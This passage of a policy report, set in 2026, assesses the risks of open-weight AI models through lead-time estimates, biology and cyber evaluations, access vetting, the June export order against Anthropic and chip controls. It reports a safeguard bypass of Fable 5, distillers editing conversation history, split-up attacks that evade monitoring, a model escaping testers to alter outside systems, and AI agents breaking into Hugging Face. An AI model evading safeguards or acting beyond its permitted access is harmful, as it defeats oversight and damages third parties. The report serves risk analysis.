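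Measuring risk against a fixed date, such as January 2026, would show the increase. But this would be unfair to the last developer to release a model. If the 24th developer kept its model private, the chance would fall only from about 9.8% to 9.0%, because the other 23 models would still be available.

The two baselines are therefore useful for different decisions. A developer wondering what its own restraint would achieve should measure from today. A government deciding whether to have common rules, or how much to spend on defence, should measure from a fixed date, because the government can affect all 24 releases.

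Not every release raises the risk by 10%. A model slightly worse than an existing one may add nothing, and better defences can bring the total risk down again. The example also assumes that someone can measure a 10% change in a rare risk, which nobody can do yet.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers have measured lead time, the months before an open-weight model matches a closed one, in several ways.

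Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. The research group Epoch AI averages the gap between open and closed models on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks each kind of model can handle, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on GreaterWrong, compares scores on 17 benchmarks. AISI's study, published in July, and Barry's ranking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, cover only hacking.

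| Who measured it | What they compared | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
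| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figure depends on when he made it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. That longer gap matters to an American company that won't use Chinese models, but an attacker can use whichever model is best.

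The difference between public and private questions suggests that the shorter estimates may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise the models' scores above their actual ability. An attacker's problems are more like the private questions, since nobody has published the answers.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on simulated networks. There were 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months earlier. The best known of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the networks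 weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan.

In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models, and the gap seemed to be narrowing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from November with a closed one from June on three newer and better defended networks, and finds that the gap has broadly held since.

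Suppose a closed model first showed some hacking ability in September 2026. If the lag between closed and open-weight models holds, Epoch AI's estimate of six or seven months means the first open-weight model would match it in March or April 2027. Under AISI's wider range, that could happen as early as January. These estimates are for the best open-weight model, and models that run on a laptop would match it later.

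### What could change the gap

Closed developers may pull ahead of open-weight developers because they can see how people use their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train directly on users' feedback, which open-weight developers mostly don't receive. It also attributes the long-term gap to economics, because leading models are getting more expensive to build and a company that gives its weights away needs another source of income. Tighter chip controls or less distillation would also widen the gap.

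AISI warned in July that its result gave little indication of whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely shown that they could, at least on AISI's newer networks. Open-weight models could still take longer to match the next jump.

The gap could also shrink without anybody training a better model. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but adding inexpensive attack software to it upset the ranking. If such software also improves open-weight models, testing the models alone will overstate the lead time. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their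 best performance. A thief who published a leading company's weights would also end that company's lead immediately.

All these figures start from the day the public could first use the closed model. Its developer may have had it for months before that and can give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

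### What novices did in a laboratory

Biological weapons are the most feared use of an unrestricted model, but most of the evidence comes from written tests. A model may answer questions about cell culture very well and still be little help to someone whose cells keep dying. The companies that Bengio and colleagues describe as adding safeguards in 2025 couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, but they hadn't found that the models would.

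Hong and colleagues therefore ran a trial with real equipment and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

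The AI made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. This comparison is useful for judging marginal risk because the baseline was the internet rather than an earlier model. If AI as a whole added little, no single release could have added much.

Even for 2025, the result is uncertain, because those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make most beginners competent at virology, but the models may still have helped.

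The trial also becomes less informative each month, because its participants used models from mid-2025. Even if open-weight models were ten months behind, the longest lead time in the table, those available in December 2026 would match closed models from about February 2026, which are newer than any in the trial. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as hacking, and that it refused none of the sensitive biology tasks.

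This evidence does not show that a newer model would have enabled the participants to succeed. People may fail because their hands are unsteady or they contaminate a dish, and better text instructions can only partly help with that. A model that could watch through a camera and correct each mistake might help more. According to GovAI's analysis, the risk would change once AI could coach someone through the laboratory and operational work. The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with more people and current models, including one without refusals.

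### What the best models did to a hardened network

Tests of hacking can be much more realistic, because real attacks also happen on computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find, and its security controls were stronger.

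In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Without human help, the models formed theories about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its networks before.

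The conditions made the attack easier in three ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. There were no active defenders, whereas a company's security staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours and lock it out. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

A separate test of GPT-6 Astra in September had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite. The best closed models had therefore improved quickly by autumn but still failed against the best-defended targets.

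Both Astra models are closed, and their public versions have safeguards, so these results measure what an unrestricted model could add later rather than now. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, didn't complete AISI's hardest network. But testers already had GPT-6 Astra in September, so based on the dates worked out above, an open-weight model might break into a network like Zero Energy by about April 2027. If it cost as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra, a criminal could make 50 attempts for under $10,000, and no provider could close the account.

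### What attackers have done so far

Records of real attacks look less alarming than the test results. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share of known flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

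Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws grows as the total grows. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. The share also doesn't reflect the number of victims, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies. Attackers may still exploit some of the flaws that researchers found in October. The figure is good evidence that AI hasn't made every known flaw dangerous, but it can't rule out an increase in attacks.

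British officials' statements changed over the autumn. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in known flaws. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But Martin reports that it also said the weaknesses weren't new and the tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities.

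For now, most of the added risk in hacking seems to come from lower costs and higher volume. A gang that used to have the staff to attack five companies a week may be able to attack fifty. That increases harm even if every method is old, and a test that measures only whether a model can do something new would miss it.

### Whether defenders can respond in time

Four months' warning is worth a lot if the defence takes a week, and much less if it takes a year. Fields differ enormously in this respect:

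| Field | What a model gives the attacker | What the defenders have to do | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with regular updates | A flaw and the code to exploit it | Write a fix and get people to install it | Often days to write, then weeks or more for slow users |
| Old devices without updates | The same | Replace them or cut them off from the network | Months or years |
| Fraud | Convincing messages in any language | Filter messages, check payments and warn customers | Never finished |
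| A new pandemic virus | Help with design and laboratory work | Develop, test, make and deliver a vaccine | Close to a year at record speed, then longer to reach everyone |

Saxe's argument that AI favours defenders is strongest for software that gets regular updates. Martin quotes Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that large companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month.

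However, publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users, and anyone who reads the code can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on this task. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases before users had the fixes, using about $1,000 of computing power. Just by getting a victim to load a web page, an attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

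This experiment is unusually direct evidence of what an open-weight model can do. It doesn't quite measure marginal risk, because skilled people could already reverse-engineer fixes and nobody timed them on the same flaws. Doing this work cheaply and mostly automatically seems to be new. Mozilla could respond by shortening the delay.

Organisational constraints may limit defenders' use of AI more than the technology does. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an agent try things at random, because only the victim suffers if it crashes the victim's server. A hospital that gives an agent the same freedom might lose its patient records, so somebody has to approve the agent's changes, test them and find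 a quiet time to make them.

Nathan Lambert played down fears about open models in April, but returned to the question after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an effort to repair the internet that has attracted more people and money. Lambert takes reports of exhausted security teams as a sign that the system is working. The teams could also be exhausted because the system is close to its limit, and the next few months should show which explanation is right.

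In biology, lead time helps much less. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Even that extraordinarily fast work took longer than any of the lead times measured above. More importantly, nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. If a government learns that a closed model can help design a new virus, it can only take general measures during the lead time, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and improving the monitoring of new diseases.

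A short delay before open release may therefore remove most of the added risk to a browser but very little of the added risk from a pandemic virus. Anyone who publishes a model's weights needs much stronger evidence that the model can't help with the virus.

### Predictions about the first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and his co-authors imagine that terrorists have already used AI in a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They then look for mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments that could have led to it. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur.

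A falsifiable prediction is one that events could prove wrong. "AI will make terrorism worse" hardly counts, since almost any attack would seem to confirm it. If someone predicted instead that the attackers would use a stripped open-weight model, evidence that they had used a hosted one would prove the prediction wrong. Writing predictions down early helps, because people on both sides will be tempted to claim that the first attack proves what they already thought, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the Belfer predictions concern how an attack would happen, so even if all nine came true, we wouldn't know how likely the attack had been.

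*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will adopt AI as it becomes part of everyday software, mainly for propaganda and recruitment, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A group might translate its videos into twenty languages one year and tailor them to individual recruits the next. If so, there may never be an obvious first attack to check the predictions against, and each new model will seem to add very little danger.

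## Restricting who may use a hosted model

A model that is harmless with one user can be dangerous with another, so a provider can reduce the danger by choosing its users, as long as it runs the model itself. It can release a new model to a few customers first, vet those who want riskier abilities, check identities, monitor use and close accounts. Each measure stops some attackers but also hinders some honest people. Governments can also restrict who uses a hosted model, but when the American government tried this in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline for everyone.

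### Staged release and Project Glasswing

Staged release gives a small group of defenders time to find and repair flaws with a new model before the public gets it, often with tighter limits. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got the model first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plans to release that model to the public.

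In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It looked for organisations whose software so many others rely on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This is a sensible way to ration a model, since one repair to a popular operating system protects everyone who installs the repair. But it does little for a small hospital whose booking system came from a local contractor. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200, or at most one in a thousand, had access.

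Restricting access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Two of Glasswing's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a smaller rival that Anthropic left out has to compete against firms with access to a better model.

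The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release theirs without safeguards.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose users now

On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Approved users get fewer refusals on security work, but Anthropic still forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

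| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a company's own systems, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
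| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Established security-testing firms find it easier to qualify for Red Team Access. A firm can apply with a single proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A firm less than a year old would probably have to wait, even if its testers were excellent.

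Applicants also have to protect their accounts, because anyone who steals an approved firm's login gets its permissions. All three tiers require more than a password to log in, and the upper two require background checks.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission, and the clients then receive finished work without using the model themselves. This may be the most realistic way for a dentist's surgery to benefit, since it probably has no security team to apply.

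OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels, according to the company's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. When choosing users, OpenAI considers their identity, their intended use, the risks and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably also favours large firms. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the specialised models.

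By November, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they needed Red access to get fewer refusals from the stronger Astra model. OpenAI said it was working to offer Blue users fewer refusals from Astra too.

### What identity checks miss

An individual who applies to Anthropic has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, and it rejects people under 18. It doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so honest researchers can be excluded because of where they live.

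These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and they give investigators a real person to look for. But a passport doesn't show what its owner intends to do, so the checks may still let through a criminal without a record or an employee of a respectable bank who plans to steal from it.

The checks can also shut out honest users because of technical faults. OpenAI admitted that a fault in its verification process caused it to remove some individuals' Blue access. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing OpenAI's ID check and then getting a message that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the researcher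 instantly. We can't tell from one complaint how common such errors are.

Even an accurate check can reject more honest people than criminals if few applicants are criminals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are criminals, and the check catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. It turns away 90 criminals and 495 honest applicants, and lets in 10 criminals. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those 10 could do with the model, which is a reason to check people who want to attack power grids more strictly than people who want to analyse a virus on an office computer.

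### Monitoring and bans

OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that vetting won't prevent all misuse, so it keeps watching users after it approves them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes software that checks an answer while the model is writing it. If something looks dangerous, the software can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if it breaks the rules.

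A suspicious request can also lead OpenAI to review the user's other conversations. This helps against people who split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did with Claude in 2025.

Monitoring slows down some legitimate work and requires the provider to keep customers' data. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days and says this policy has "real costs" with customers. A law firm with confidential files may prefer a downloaded model for this reason.

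Filters also block harmless requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company leaves a "safety margin", so its filters stop requests that are probably harmless as well as those that are clearly dangerous. A user who finds a trick to get slightly past the filter will usually unlock only something in the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than before and accepted that this would frustrate customers.

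A ban stops an account from doing more harm once the provider has noticed a problem. It can't undo earlier harm or stop the person from trying elsewhere, and a mistaken ban could leave a tester without a tool in the middle of a job.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which had strict limits on hacking, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer limits.

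On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, prohibiting it from exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, without an "individually-validated license". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

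The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such notices take effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular leading AI model.

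The ban covered people who were neither American citizens nor lawful residents, even if they were inside the United States. It applied equally to a novelist in Toronto, a Russian intelligence officer, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Checking customers' passports wouldn't have been enough, because companies build hosted models into their own software. An American retailer might have one account with Anthropic, through which programmers in Poland and shoppers in Peru send requests without logging in to Claude. Anthropic's current vetting scheme verifies an organisation mainly through its name, address and registration number, which don't reveal its employees' nationalities. A similar order today might therefore cause another general shutdown.

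Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, has some Canadian programmers working in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals also asked the government to lift the order.

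### The reported reason

Lutnick's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks said the trick made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws.

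Anthropic then tested eight other models on the exploit from Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 model and Kimi K2.7, an older relative of the open-weight Kimi K3. All eight could produce the same demonstration. These are the company's own results, but other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the results are right, that trick gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so closing Fable 5 did very little to reduce the danger from it. The test doesn't settle whether Anthropic took the warning seriously enough at first.

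Four members of Congress raised the same issue in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether other public models, including unrestricted open-weight ones, had the ability that worried the department, and whether officials had tested every model by the same standard.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. The exemption covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. In effect, the government had replaced a nationality test with its own vetting of organisations. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return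 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

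As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

There are no reliable figures on where customers went during the 18-day shutdown, so we know little about how many changed developer. Many could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing provider, or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic decided to keep it in some of its subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this decision to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is one commentator's view of Anthropic's pricing after the shutdown.

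### The request to OpenAI

Most of those customers couldn't use GPT-5.6 in June because the White House had asked OpenAI to hold it back. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

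On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No published order forced OpenAI to comply, but refusing would have been risky, since it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight. OpenAI complied in the hope of a general release within weeks, but objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from defenders and other users.

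### What a government can switch off

The June order worked quickly because one company, subject to American law, controlled access to both models. No such order could switch off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The power to close a hosted model is strongest against providers that already monitor their users. This power could be valuable if a model turned out to be exceptionally dangerous and had no comparable substitute. In June, by Anthropic's account, the government closed a model whose users were closely monitored, while other models that could do the same thing stayed available.

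Frequent use of this power could also weaken it. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. A German manufacturer that fears another shutdown now has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, even if it would rather use Claude. If enough customers do this, governments and the companies that monitor AI use will have less influence over how people use it.

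### Whether using a hosted model is an export

American export rules cover physical goods and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing this information to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows a Brazilian colleague controlled plans for a jet engine, the law may treat this as an export to Brazil.

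It is much less clear what a company exports when a foreigner asks a hosted model a question. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities.

The weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might need to fix the problem.

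A model's answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology, and the user certainly receives it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the order restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers or tools.

**Access to the running model.** This theory is the broadest and best fits the order, but it departs from the government's earlier position. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

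The government could reply that a hosted model gives away more than ordinary online software does, because a foreign developer could use its answers to build a competing model through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can partly work out the source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with Claude a deemed export.

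The order's scope is another difficulty. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner. Lutnick also cited a power to set temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power isn't tied to particular countries, but it still applies to exports, so citing it doesn't settle whether access to a hosted model counts as an export.

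Judging by the published arguments, the critics have the stronger case about access, though Rozenshtein considers the government's overall legal theory plausible. Legion asked a court to strike down the order, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so the court no longer had an immediate need to rule.

Whether remote use counts as an export matters to companies other than Anthropic. If it does, the government could require a licence before a foreign customer uses an online tool that finds software flaws, and an American company might need one before its own foreign employees use the tool. If it doesn't, the government would need another legal power to bar foreigners from a hosted model.

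Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four members of Congress who questioned the June order, also supports a legal power to shut models down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

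## Rules for open weights, chips and hosting sites

A kill switch can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but a government can still regulate others involved, such as chip sellers, sites that host the model and businesses that build it into products.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage at which many people depend on a few suppliers, as they do for chips but not for copies of a file that is already public.

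### The chips that train a model

Advanced AI chips are scarce and traceable, unlike a file of weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) concludes that computing power is the only thing governments can realistically control. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this "a path of least resistance".

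The US Commerce Department released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is from one of these places, so a developer in Beijing can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Dublin.

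"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. NVIDIA's H100, a common chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, that many would need about a year to do 10^25 calculations, the amount at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips to train a modest model or run a finished one, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

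The rule adds up the chips in data centres that are linked to work as one. A developer could stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. This would suit small experiments better than one big training run, because the chips in a big run have to exchange results constantly. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The department is taking comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

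The rule doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, and smuggled chips escape it. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the department also tightened licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for NVIDIA chips with one company, Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have ended up in China. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says America's allies enforce chip controls unevenly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because developers are finding ways to do more with fewer of them.

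Chip controls could also have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese startups struggle to serve their users and train their next models with the chips they have. He lists this as one reason open release appeals to them, since people who download a model run it on their own chips. The November rule may therefore delay the next Chinese model but also give its developer another reason to publish the weights.

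### Distillation from closed models

The United States has no specific rule against distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that used it to steal American technology. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a republished Reuters story, reported that officials had not punished anyone by 20 November. Zhou (2026) found the same in October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. No Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List for distillation. Foreign organisations on that list need a licence to receive American technology.

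For now, closed developers have to protect themselves. Anthropic announced new defences in October, after what it described as industrial-scale distillation attempts. One of them, "preserved thinking", stops users from editing conversation history, which distillers had apparently done to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning. This works against people who would ignore a law, but it may also annoy honest programmers who edit old messages to correct mistakes.

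Going to court is harder. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the best legal argument against distillation, but a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. If a reseller in Singapore buys access to Claude and passes two million answers to a broker, who sells them to a developer in Hangzhou, Anthropic has a contract only with the reseller. Sanctions could apply to the developer if the government could show where the developer got its training data.

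A developer that loses access to one closed model can collect answers from another. It can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model, often with permission, since licences such as DeepSeek's MIT licence allow almost any use. Stopping distillation from closed models therefore won't keep an ability from spreading among open models once one of them has it.

### Testing before release

The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for leading models and has published little about it. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticised it in Tech Policy Press in August for apparently leaving out open-weight models. He calls the review "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention.

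MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, a mistake by the outside testers let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, Muse Spark 1.2 would apparently face less government scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could never recall 1.2 once its weights were published. A company that wanted to avoid the review would therefore have a reason to publish its model's weights.

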